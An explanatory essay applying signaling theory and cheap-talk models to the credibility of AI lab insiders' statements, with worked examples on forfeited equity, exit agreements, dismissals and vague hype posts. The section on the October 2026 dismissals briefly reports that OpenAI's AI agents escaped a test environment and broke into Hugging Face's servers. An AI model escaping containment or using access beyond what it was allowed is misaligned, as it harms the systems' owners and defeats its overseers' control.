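# Costly signals and cheap talk in what AI lab insiders say

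## What makes a statement costly, and what AI lab employees have to lose

Signaling theory studies how one party can convince another of something the other cannot observe directly. Economists built early models of it around hiring, and biologists use similar models to explain animal displays. The theory is also relevant to companies that build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Insiders at these companies (current and former employees, executives and board members) make public claims about how dangerous the technology is and how quickly it is advancing. Much of the evidence is inside the companies, so outsiders often have little to judge a claim by except the claim itself and the circumstances in which the insider made it.

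Those circumstances vary a good deal. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned over the dangers of AI two months before he would have come to own any of his shares in the company, as Mills reported in *Scoop* (2026). In an invented case for comparison, a current employee of another lab writes on social media that the model now in training has left the whole team speechless and that the world is not ready for it.

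Both speakers may be honest and right, but a listener still has reason to weigh their statements differently. The excited employee could have written the same words about a disappointing model and lost nothing. Few researchers would resign with a warning and give up their shares if they saw no danger.

### Signals and cheap talk

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) uses "signal" for any observable output that carries information about a person, company or product. Silence or a resignation can be a signal in this sense. Rosenstock adds that declaring good intentions does not by itself signal them. Listeners learn something from such a declaration only if people who make one behave better than people who do not.

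Cheap talk is a statement that the listener cannot check and that costs the speaker nothing directly, whether it is true or false. In economics the term describes only payoffs, and cheap talk can be both true and useful. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows this with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. The employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally's ability is high, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and the undemanding one 0. If her ability is low, the demanding job is worth 0 to her and the undemanding one 1. She has no reason to lie, because a lie would get her the job that is worth less to her. She states her ability, and the employer believes her without needing a diploma as proof.

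If the demanding job instead pays so well that it is worth 2 to Sally even when her ability is low, she will claim high ability in either case, and her words will no longer help the employer. Wolitzky (2024) shows more generally in *Lecture 4* that no equilibrium of a cheap talk game is informative if the sender always wants the same response. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that when the two sides' interests partly align, imprecise talk can still convey some information.

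The excited employee looks more like the Sally who wants the better job regardless. Someone who owns shares in a lab and enjoys the standing of working there would like outsiders to think the lab is ahead whether or not it is. This is a reason to discount the post, but not to ignore it completely. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should.

### Spence's hiring example

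When interests conflict like this, a speaker needs more than words alone to be believed. A costly signal is a statement or act that is informative because sending it falsely would not be worthwhile. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard model.

An employer cannot tell good applicants from weak ones before hiring them. Some workers are worth 1 to the employer and the rest are worth 2. Any of them can acquire as much education as they choose. In this example education does not affect a worker's output, but it does have a cost, which Spence takes to include time and mental strain as well as money. Education is harder for weaker workers, so y units have a cost of y for a worker worth 1 and y/2 for a worker worth 2.

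Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y\* of education is worth 2 and everyone else is worth 1, and sets wages to match. Workers then choose either no education or exactly y\*, because any other amount adds cost without raising the wage. A worker worth 1 can earn 1 with no education, or 2 minus the cost y\*, and so skips education if 1 > 2 − y\*, which means y\* > 1. A worker worth 2 bears only half the cost, and so gets the education if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, which means y\* < 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, and the employer's belief is confirmed when it later sees what each worker produces.

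Three possible education requirements illustrate what happens below, inside and above the range. A worker who skips education nets 1 in every case.

| Required level y\* | Net pay with education, worker worth 1 | Net pay with education, worker worth 2 | Who acquires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Everyone |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Only workers worth 2 |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | No one |

A separating cost, like the one in the middle row, is high enough to deter those who lack the quality in question but low enough that those who have it will still accept it. The model does not determine a single level within that range. A requirement of 1.1 sorts workers as well as a requirement of 1.9 and wastes less. If half the workers are of each kind and nobody signals, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. Under any separating requirement, the better workers net less than 1.5 and the weaker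 ones net 1, so everyone would prefer having no signal, as Spence points out.

Education informs the employer in this example because it costs less productive workers more, not simply because it is expensive. Spence calls this difference in costs his critical assumption. Suppose instead that education cost every worker the full y. Workers worth 1 would still skip it only if y\* were above 1, but workers worth 2 would now get it only if y\* were below 1. No requirement satisfies both conditions, so raising the requirement only changes the outcome from everyone meeting it to no one meeting it.

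Biologists have long argued over whether a signal must be costly to be honest. Amotz Zahavi's Handicap Principle holds that it must be costly to the honest sender. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, derived a general solution for a wide class of signaling games and found that the cost to honest senders at equilibrium can take any value, including zero. It can even be negative, so that the signal benefits its sender. Honesty depends instead on what a sender would gain or lose by departing from the honest signal. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports an experiment with human participants that compared costs for high-quality senders alone with trade-offs that differ between low- and high-quality senders, and found that such trade-offs maintain honesty.

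So a statement's credibility depends mainly on how differently an honest speaker and a dishonest one would weigh everything they stand to gain and lose by making it, rather than on the size of the sacrifice.

### An insider who may have seen something

Suppose an engineer at an AI lab would forfeit $1 million in shares by resigning publicly and warning that the next model is dangerous. Outsiders do not know whether the engineer has seen evidence of danger. The figures that follow are invented.

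Suppose an engineer who has seen alarming test results would value resigning at $3 million, because she wants her warning to work and would be glad to stop helping to build the system. Another engineer, who has seen nothing alarming and doesn't believe the warning, might still value the attention and invitations at $400,000. If resigning means forfeiting shares worth $1 million, the first engineer comes out $2 million ahead and the second $600,000 behind, so only the first resigns. If the shares were worth $200,000, both would gain by resigning. If they were worth $5 million, both would keep quiet, and the public would lose a true warning. In this example, resigning distinguishes the two engineers only when the forfeited shares are worth between $400,000 and $3 million.

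The workers in Spence's example earn the same reward but face different costs, while the two engineers face the same cost but expect different rewards. Either arrangement can separate honest senders from dishonest ones, because only the net payoff matters. A listener therefore has to ask about gains as well as losses. The net cost of a statement is what the speaker gives up or risks by making it, minus what the speaker gains. If a rival company has offered to replace the bluffer's shares, the bluffer still forfeits as much as before, but losing the shares is no longer a deterrent.

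Spence's model is hard to apply to AI insiders because outsiders have no record comparable to an employer's. Spence's employer hires repeatedly and learns what each worker was worth, so a wrong belief about education does not last. Few people have resigned from AI labs in this way, and claims about future catastrophe may not be settled for years. If a catastrophe does happen, it may leave nobody to learn from it. Listeners can use Spence's reasoning about incentives, but they have to estimate the payoffs themselves, and they will sometimes get them badly wrong.

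Another engineer has seen no test results but is convinced of the danger because of lunchtime conversations and a pessimistic temperament. This engineer also values a successful warning at $3 million, and also resigns. Forfeiting shares deters bluffers but not people who are sincerely mistaken. The sacrifice suggests that the speaker believes the claim, but it supports the claim itself only to the extent that people who believe it tend to have good evidence for it.

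### Costs that depend on being right

Forfeited shares are a sunk cost, which the speaker bears whether or not the claim proves true. An engineer who gives up shares to warn that a model is dangerous does not get them back, whether the model turns out to be harmless or as bad as she feared. A contingent cost, such as a lost bet, is one the speaker bears only if the claim proves false.

CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, makes a similar distinction in a brief on how governments and companies can show their intentions about AI. The brief separates sunk costs, which the sender factors in from the start, from "tying hands," or making a public commitment in front of an audience that will punish a retreat. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price after backing down or failing to make good. That definition fits tying hands better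 than sunk costs, which the sender can't recover even by following through. It is also written for promises and threats, whereas an insider's warning is usually a factual claim, for which the nearest equivalent to backing down is turning out to be wrong.

Contingent costs are useful because a dishonest speaker expects to pay more than an honest one. Suppose an insider publicly bets $100,000 at even odds that a specific, checkable event will happen within a year. If she thinks the event is 90% likely, she expects to gain $80,000. A bluffer who privately thinks it is 10% likely expects to lose $80,000. The honest speaker expects to profit, so her bet is the kind of negative-cost honest signal that Számadó and colleagues describe. A sincerely mistaken speaker will accept the bet too, so when the bet is made, a listener still learns mainly about sincerity. But a person with money at stake has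 a reason to check the evidence first, and after a year everyone can see who was right.

### Putting a number on it

A listener can express all this as a likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 6 in every 1,000 insiders would resign and forfeit shares if a certain danger were real, and 2 in 1,000 would do so if it were not. The ratio is 3. A listener who had given the danger one chance in five, or odds of 1 to 4, multiplies those odds by the ratio:

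1:4 × 3 = 3:4, or about 43%.

Suppose 300 in 1,000 employees would write the excited post about an unreleased model if the model were a great advance, and 250 in 1,000 would write it if the model were ordinary. The ratio is 1.2, so a listener who started with a 20% belief that the model was a great advance would end at about 23%. The post is weak evidence because employees would write it nearly as often in either case. The rarity of resignations doesn't affect the calculation, which uses only the ratio.

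The ratio also depends on which claim the listener is evaluating. The same resignation might be 30 times more probable from a person who believes in the danger than from one who doesn't, but only 3 times more probable if the danger is real than if it isn't.

### What lab employees hold

How much an insider stands to lose depends mostly on how labs pay people, and a large part of that pay is equity, either shares or options. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so its value is roughly the gap between that price and the current one. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's regulatory filing that Anthropic employees held around 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, along with over 1.1 billion units of other equity pay. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which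 gave an employee with 10,000 options at the average price a paper gain of about $800,000.

A new employee does not own the whole grant at once. Vesting is the schedule by which an employee comes to own granted shares, and anyone who leaves ordinarily forfeits whatever has not yet vested. At a typical startup the employee waits a year for the first 25%, according to Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. Imagine a grant worth $4 million that vests over four years on those terms. An employee who resigns after 11 months leaves with nothing. One who resigns just after the first anniversary keeps $1 million and gives up $3 million, and one who resigns after four years gives up none of it. (The unvested part is also pay for work not yet done, so the true loss is smaller than the forfeited sum whenever another job would pay well.)

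The AI labs have been shortening the wait before employees' equity starts to vest. OpenAI cut it from 12 months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was abolishing it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). An OpenAI executive told staff that the aim was to encourage new employees to take risks, but the change also means that they lose less money if they quit early. At Anthropic the wait was still six months in September 2026, by Coxon's account to Mills, so a person who resigned after four months there lost the entire grant, while someone who did so at OpenAI could keep the portion already vested.

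While a company is private, its shares have no open market, and employees can generally sell their vested shares only when the company arranges or permits a sale. After a listing, they can sell in stages. Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026). Until they sell, employees and former employees have a personal interest in the share price, and so in what the public believes about the company.

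Contracts create another risk for employees who speak. A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to disclose internal information, often even after they leave. An insider bound by one can state a conclusion but cannot share the test results behind it without risking a lawsuit, which is a large part of why outsiders have to judge the speaker instead. A non-disparagement agreement forbids someone to criticize a present or former employer but leaves them free to praise it. Where such agreements are common, insiders' public statements will be more favorable overall than their actual opinions, and a critical statement from someone still bound by an agreement deserves some extra weight.

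The sums at stake grew quickly in 2026. In February, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) described that figure as the highest of any technology startup in history. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion after its mid-2026 funding round, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, and at $1.5 trillion when it listed in November. Fore put the combined holdings of Anthropic's employees at the listing price at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 people. Individual holdings vary widely from that average because early employees hold so much of the total. Cameron cites one set of estimates in which up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 hold more than $100 million, which would leave nearly half the staff below $10 million.

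How much a rising valuation adds to the cost of a warning depends on what the employee already owns. A recent hire with nothing vested would give up more money by resigning, perhaps so much that even someone with good evidence would stay. An early employee who already owns $100 million in vested stock could give up another $1 million with very little change to how they live. In Spence's terms, the cost is whatever the sender feels as a loss, so the same $1 million can be a separating cost for the recent hire and almost no cost for the early employee.

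## Working out what a statement cost the speaker

A listener first needs to identify which act's cost to assess and when the speaker decided on it. An employee may resign in March, refuse to sign an agreement in April and publish an essay in June. Each decision has its own cost, and a large sacrifice in April doesn't make the essay costly. The date matters because a cost is evidence of the speaker's beliefs only if the speaker could foresee it when deciding.

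To work out what a statement cost the speaker, the listener lists what the speaker gave up, what they put at risk, and what they stood to gain, then crosses out everything that would have happened anyway. The net cost is the remaining losses and risks minus the remaining gains. The listener then compares it with what the speaker owned.

### The steps in order

An estimate of what a statement cost should start with what the speaker certainly gave up. For a lab employee, the largest loss is usually equity, and it matters whether the equity had vested. Employees forfeit unvested shares by leaving, so Jacob Coxon would have lost his even if he had resigned without saying anything. An employee normally keeps vested shares, so a statement puts them at risk only if the company can take them back or stop the owner from selling them. OpenAI could do both until 2024.

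A speaker can also risk losing future jobs in the industry, references, and friendships with colleagues who still hold shares. They can risk being sued over confidentiality too, though whistleblower laws make that less likely in some places. Each risk counts as its size multiplied by its probability, as the speaker saw it at the time.

Signing a statement by name raises most of these risks. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to respect a "right to warn" the public. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, counts six anonymous signers, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda signed by name while working at Google DeepMind. An anonymous signer runs less risk but also gets no attention. Outsiders also can't look up an anonymous signer's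 vesting dates or next job, so they can't work out what else the signer stood to gain or lose.

Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, and two other named signers, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic. Their careers survived, but they could not have been sure of that in June 2024. Someone who signs a similar letter today can see how they fared and expect less harm to their own career.

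The third list covers what the speaker gained, such as attention, a new job, donors, an investment business or a book. Speakers have more reason to mention what they lost than what they gained, and some gains take a year or two to appear, so this list usually needs updating. Only gains the speaker could reasonably have expected count when judging what they believed.

The last step is to leave out any loss or gain the speaker would have had without making the statement. Suppose a researcher resigns and publishes a warning on the same day (the figures are invented). She gives up $2 million in unvested shares. She sees a 5% chance of a lawsuit that would cost her $600,000, for an expected cost of $30,000, and she expects to miss out on jobs worth $300,000 to her. She also expects to earn $130,000 from talks and a book. Resigning and publishing the warning therefore costs her a net $2.2 million.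 But if she had already accepted a university post and would have left that month anyway, she would have lost the shares with or without the warning, so the warning itself cost her $200,000.

The loss a speaker expected when she made a statement is better evidence of how strongly she believed it than the loss she later suffered. Someone with $3 million in unvested shares who sees a 2% chance that the company will dismiss her for a public criticism accepts an expected loss of $60,000. If the company does dismiss her, news reports will give the $3 million figure, which is 50 times the loss she accepted. Similarly, a speaker who expected to lose $3 million but lost nothing has still shown a willingness to lose it.

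### Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit papers

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, working mainly on forecasting. He resigned in April 2024 and announced it on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. He had come to think that OpenAI was neglecting safety in its hurry to build more capable systems. In his April posts, he did not mention that he had refused to sign the company's exit papers.

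Those papers contained a non-disparagement agreement. The journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen it, described its terms in a May 17 Vox article that the software blogger Willison quotes. The agreement barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that it existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all of their vested equity. According to a later Vox report that Hasnain excerpts on a reading blog, a separation letter gave former employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity.

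OpenAI also made a milder threat. When one former employee declined to sign and consulted a lawyer, the company stopped writing about canceling his equity and instead told him he might be unable to sell it. Because OpenAI is private, being unable to sell could also have cost him a lot of money.

Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called it "egregious and unusual" for a company to threaten vested equity. The practice also made a former employee's sincerity easier to judge. At most companies it is hard to say what the freedom to criticize is worth to a person who leaves, but OpenAI's paperwork specified what each departing employee would have to give up for it.

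Kokotajlo had already decided to resign, so he would lose his salary and any unvested equity whether or not he signed. Refusing to sign put only his vested equity at stake. In a LessWrong thread started by simeon_c, another user asked how much Kokotajlo had passed up. He answered on May 11 that it was hard to value but was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. When asked what the percentage meant, he confirmed that the family had given up $85 for every $15 it had left. AIWI reports that news outlets later estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. These figures suggest that the family would have had about $300,000 to $350,000 left.

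Economists often assume that equal percentage losses hurt people equally. On that assumption, an early lab employee with $100 million would have to give up $85 million to match Kokotajlo's sacrifice. The comparison somewhat overstates his loss, because a former OpenAI researcher can expect to earn well again, so 85% of his family's savings is a smaller share of its lifetime earnings.

In the same exchange he said he had refused because he hoped to keep the ability to criticize OpenAI in the future, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say and was "a bit scared of media attention." He also remained under the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined. He therefore didn't refuse in order to give any particular warning. His refusal is good evidence that he had stopped trusting the company and thought it important that former employees could say so. It is much weaker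 evidence for the forecasts he has published since, because he could have made many of them without criticizing OpenAI.

Kokotajlo could also have expected some gains from refusing to sign. One commenter argued that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement with a major AI company should be ruled out of leadership positions in AI safety, so signing would have been a disadvantage for someone who wanted that kind of career. simeon_c proposed that funders repay part of what he had lost. In September 2024 TIME put him on its list of the 100 most influential people in AI (*Daniel Kokotajlo*, 2024), and he now runs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit.

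But most of this came after the refusal, and he does not seem to have sought it. He kept quiet about the equity for weeks and gave the figure only when someone asked. A skeptic could reasonably count the standing he might have expected to gain among people who worry about AI risk, but it would have to be worth more than $1.5 million to him to cancel the loss.

### A cost that came back

On May 18, the day after Piper's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He also said that OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he had not known about it, as Getahun reported in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. Days later Vox published leaked documents showing that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms, according to Gizmodo.

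OpenAI then wrote to former employees that it had not canceled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from their existing non-disparagement agreements, except where both sides had promised not to criticize each other. Kokotajlo kept his equity, so his refusal cost him little or no money in the end.

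It still counts as a costly signal if he expected to lose the equity when he refused, and the evidence suggests that he did. He later wrote that the paperwork and his conversations with OpenAI had made it clear he would lose the equity within 60 days, and that he and his wife had thought hard about the decision. In a comment on May 11, six days before the Vox report, he already described the equity as something he had given up. If the 60 days ran from his departure in April, he could still have changed his mind and signed at any point before Altman posted.

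One reason for doubt is that the threat may not have been legally sound. Another LessWrong commenter thought that OpenAI would probably fail in court if it tried to take vested equity from people who refused to sign. But even if Kokotajlo had privately given himself an even chance of winning the equity back, his expected loss would have been $850,000 to $1 million before legal fees, still nearly three times what his family had left.

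Since the policy change, people leaving OpenAI have no longer had to give up vested equity to stay free to criticize it, so refusing to sign away that freedom is now much weaker evidence of conviction. Under the old policy, the threat of losing equity was enough to deter most people from refusing. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed. Many of them may have had nothing critical to say, but others may have had serious concerns but been unable to afford refusing, so a former employee's signature is weak evidence of what they thought of OpenAI.

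### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical point of contact.

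OpenAI said it had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told reporters that each of them had broken policy more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI also gave NPR a memo in which one of its research leaders strongly agreed with the three researchers' safety recommendations and denied that the company fires people for raising concerns. It did not disclose the specific conduct that led to the dismissals, Forlini noted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

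The three researchers describe it differently. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang wrote that OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

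They gave more detail in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies that they made public on October 8. Wang had been given access to the recruiting inbox and later asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had checked in with his managers. All three believed they had acted within the company's norms, and they worried that the dismissals would make their former colleagues afraid to speak.

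Losing a job shows how much someone cared about safety only to the extent that they saw the dismissal coming and went ahead anyway. OpenAI says it dismissed the three researchers for mishandling information, which is not evidence of how strongly they believed in any warning. The researchers say they were doing ordinary work and were surprised to be dismissed. The signal would be strongest if someone had knowingly broken a rule to get important information to outside evaluators and accepted the likely punishment. OpenAI has not described the case that way, and the researchers deny breaking the rules.

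Kokotajlo, by contrast, had written notice of what his decision would cost him before he made it. Outsiders can infer less from the dismissed employees' loss about what they believed beforehand. This doesn't make him more honest than they are, and they may have lost more money than he did. If their account is right, the dismissals are important evidence on a separate question, how OpenAI treats its safety staff.

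The letter was a separate decision with its own risks. The researchers had already lost their jobs by October 8, and staying silent would not have brought them back. They still risked being sued, having a harder time finding work at other companies, and losing the goodwill of friends who remained at OpenAI. But the letter also let them defend their reputations, which almost anyone in their position would want to do, including someone who had broken the rules. That is a reason to give their general description of their motives little weight.

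Some of the researchers' specific claims would be riskier to invent than a general statement about putting safety first. OpenAI should have records of Wang's request to the IT department and of her report to the executive, so if those claims were false, the company could say so and embarrass her. The researchers don't mention shares or severance pay in the letter. If OpenAI offered them money to stay silent and they turned it down, publishing cost them much more than it appears.

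The dismissals also made speaking out riskier for everyone else. Wang warned that remaining employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups "could be next." Employees who believe her and speak anyway are accepting a larger risk than she thought she was taking, so their statements deserve somewhat more weight than the same statements would have in September.

### Aschenbrenner's loss and his later fund

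Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024, he said he had written a memo saying the company was poorly protected against espionage, especially by China, and had sent it to the board after a major security incident. He said the human resources department gave him a formal warning for sending it.

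OpenAI later fired him, mainly on the grounds that he had leaked information. He says the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for feedback, after removing the confidential parts. He also says the company told him it would only have given him a warning if not for the security memo. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

OpenAI dismissed him shortly before his equity would have vested. It offered to let him have the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed the exit papers, and he refused. The dismissal reveals little about his conviction because it wasn't his decision, but he chose to refuse the equity knowing how much he was turning down.

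He soon had large gains to set against that loss. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays predicting very rapid AI progress and criticizing the labs' security. The essays made him well known, and he started an investment fund of the same name that bets on the growth of AI. By August 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal. An annual fee of 1%, modest for a hedge fund, would bring in $15 million a year before expenses, about 15 times the equity he refused.

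In hindsight, leaving OpenAI without signing seems to have paid off extremely well. But subtracting the fund's revenue from the cost of his refusal would be a mistake, because his sincerity should be judged by what he expected when he turned down the equity, and outsiders don't know that. He may not have expected investors to give him so much money. If he already had backers in mind and thought an uncensored essay would attract them, the refusal was closer to a business investment than a sacrifice.

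The fund has a clearer effect on what he has said since he started it. Predicting rapid progress may attract clients or raise the value of what the fund holds, which a listener should count as a gain. But he also stands to lose money and clients if progress stalls, a contingent cost that most commentators don't have. The fund is therefore both a reason to be suspicious of his forecasts of AI progress and some evidence that he believes them.

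### A ledger for the three cases

The table applies the same questions to each case. When an entry is unknown, it is better to ask how large the missing figure would have to be to change the result than to count it as zero. For Kokotajlo it would have to be very large, but a single fact about severance could change the result for the October letter.

| | Kokotajlo refuses to sign, 2024 | Korbak, Wang and Balesni publish their letter, 2026 | Aschenbrenner refuses to sign, 2024 |
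|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up | Vested equity, about $1.7–2 million | Unknown; possibly severance | Equity worth close to $1 million |
| Put at risk | Jobs, legal trouble; size unknown | Jobs, legal trouble, friendships; size unknown | Jobs, legal trouble; size unknown |
| Could expect to gain | Freedom to criticize, some standing in AI safety | A defense of their reputations, public support | Freedom to criticize; any business plans unknown |
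| Gained later | Public recognition, leadership of a nonprofit | Unknown | A fund managing over $1.5 billion |
| Would have lost anyway | Salary and any unvested equity | Jobs and any unvested equity | Job |
| Chosen or suffered | Chosen | Letter chosen, dismissals suffered | Refusal chosen, dismissal suffered |
| Knew the cost beforehand | Yes | Not the dismissals, by their account | Yes, for the equity |
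| Share of wealth | At least 85%, by his estimate | Unknown | Unknown |
| Got it back | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Net cost expected at the time | High | Unknown; low if no money depended on silence | Up to about $1 million, less unknown expected gains |

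## Reading hopeful hints and vague posts by current employees

Outsiders hear far more from people who still work at a lab than from people who have left, and most of it is hopeful. Much of it is also vagueposting, or posting hints about unreleased work that are too vague to prove wrong. In early 2026 Atty Eleti, of OpenAI's voice team, wrote that he was "so excited for what comes next" and asked users what they would want from a new omni model, one that handles text, images, audio and video together. Brandon McKinzie, a researcher at the company, replied that such a model "sounds like a great idea," as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI employees hint at a new omni model*.

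Neither Eleti nor McKinzie risks embarrassment, whatever OpenAI does. If it releases an omni model, both posts will look like inside knowledge, and if it never does, Eleti's can be read as a request for ideas from customers and McKinzie's as friendliness.

### Why a hint costs so little

A lab may fire employees for revealing secrets, but it has little reason to fire them for a post that reveals none. The attention such a post attracts may also bring the lab customers, recruits and investors.

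Employees can also see what their employer would rather not publicize. Bonifield (2025) relayed a Wired report that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic downsides of AI, and that at least two employees had left over restrictions on research. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that his team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. Like non-disparagement agreements, such pressure may make employees' public posts more hopeful than the views of the staff as a whole.

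Shares are a weaker motive for any single post than they may appear. If a post raised Anthropic's share price by 0.1%, an employee with 10,000 shares at the listing price of $83 would gain $830, and someone with the average holding of about $44 million would gain $44,000. But one researcher's post will rarely move the share price of a company worth more than a trillion dollars by even 0.1%. Ownership probably matters more because it gives thousands of colleagues the same reason to sound hopeful. For an individual, being known for working on the most exciting model in the world may be the larger reward.

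### What biased talk can still convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how much a listener can learn from cheap talk by a speaker known to be biased. In the simplest version of the model, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, and the listener knows only that every value is equally likely. Here the number can stand for how good an unreleased AI model is, from a flop at 0 to a historic advance at 1. The listener wants an estimate as close to the truth as possible. The speaker wants the listener's estimate to be too high by a fixed amount b, the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual estimate and the estimate that side wants.

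Suppose b is 0.1 and the model's true quality is 0.5, so the employee wants outsiders to believe 0.6. If they took her numbers literally, she would say 0.6. Once they learned to subtract 0.1, she would say 0.7, and they would have to subtract more. Each correction would lead her to exaggerate further, so outsiders could not rely on a precise number to tell them the model's true quality.

An employee who wants to exaggerate slightly may still tell the truth if she has only two rough messages to choose from. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and everyone understands "ordinary" to mean below 0.3 and "great" to mean above it. Listeners estimate the middle of the range, which is 0.15 for "ordinary" and 0.65 for "great." An employee whose model is at 0.2 would like them to believe 0.3. "Ordinary" leaves their estimate 0.15 below that and "great" would put it 0.35 above, so she tells the truth.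 If the model is at exactly 0.3, she wants an estimate of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so she has no preference. Above that point she prefers "great."

A biased speaker can be honest only in coarse terms, because she is tempted to exaggerate a little but not a lot. If she can choose among many finely graded words, one of them always suits her slightly better than the true one, but if she has only two words, lying would mean exaggerating more than she wants.

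The position of the dividing line follows from the speaker's indifference there. If the line is at x, the two estimates are x/2 and (1 + x)/2, and the point halfway between them is x/2 + 1/4. A speaker at the line wants x + b, and is indifferent only if that equals the halfway point:

x + b = x/2 + 1/4, so x = 1/2 − 2b.

A bias of 0.1 puts the line at 0.3. A bias of 0.3 would put it at −0.1, which is outside the scale, so the scale can't be divided. An employee that biased would say "great" about everything, and listeners would learn nothing from it.

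By the same reasoning, when there are more messages, each range is 4b wider than the one below it. If there are N ranges and the lowest has width w, their widths add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, 2N(N − 1)b must be less than 1, and the largest N that satisfies this is the greatest number of distinct messages the speaker can use.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Ranges they stand for | Reduction in the listener's average squared error |
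|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0–0.04, 0.04–0.16, 0.16–0.36, 0.36–0.64, 0.64–1 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 63% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0–1 | None |

When speakers lean toward optimism, the highest rating always covers the widest range of models, so bad news stays fairly precise and good news becomes vague. At a bias of 0.1, "great" covers 70% of all possible models, including many that are only middling. An employee who admits that a model is disappointing therefore tells outsiders more than one who praises it.

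These figures are upper limits. The model also has an equilibrium in which listeners ignore everything, so speakers don't bother to choose their words. Listeners also need to know roughly how biased the speaker is, and outsiders seldom do. In the model, the speaker wants the estimate to rise and fall with the truth, as an employee might who hopes to impress people but doesn't want to disappoint them on release day. An employee who just wants the highest possible estimate conveys nothing, like Sally when she wants the demanding job regardless.

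Vague posts usually convey less than even the two-message version allows, because nobody has agreed what quality of model justifies "so excited for what comes next." In the two-message version, "great" has an agreed meaning, so a listener who later finds that the model's quality is 0.1 knows that the speaker misused the word.

### The AGI rumor of January 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it was testing o3, a model designed to reason at length before answering. In January Sam Altman wrote on his blog that he was confident the company knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Stephen McAleer, an OpenAI researcher, posted that he missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence," The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's reasoning expert sees "lots of vague AI hype" on social media* (2025).

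Outsiders began to treat the staff's mood as evidence. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, noted that OpenAI employees had become "weirdly, almost euphorically, optimistic" and suggested that the improvement up to o3 might be why. He thought the company might have crossed the threshold to AI that improves itself. Rumors that OpenAI had already secretly built AGI then went viral on X, according to *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (Nolan, 2025).

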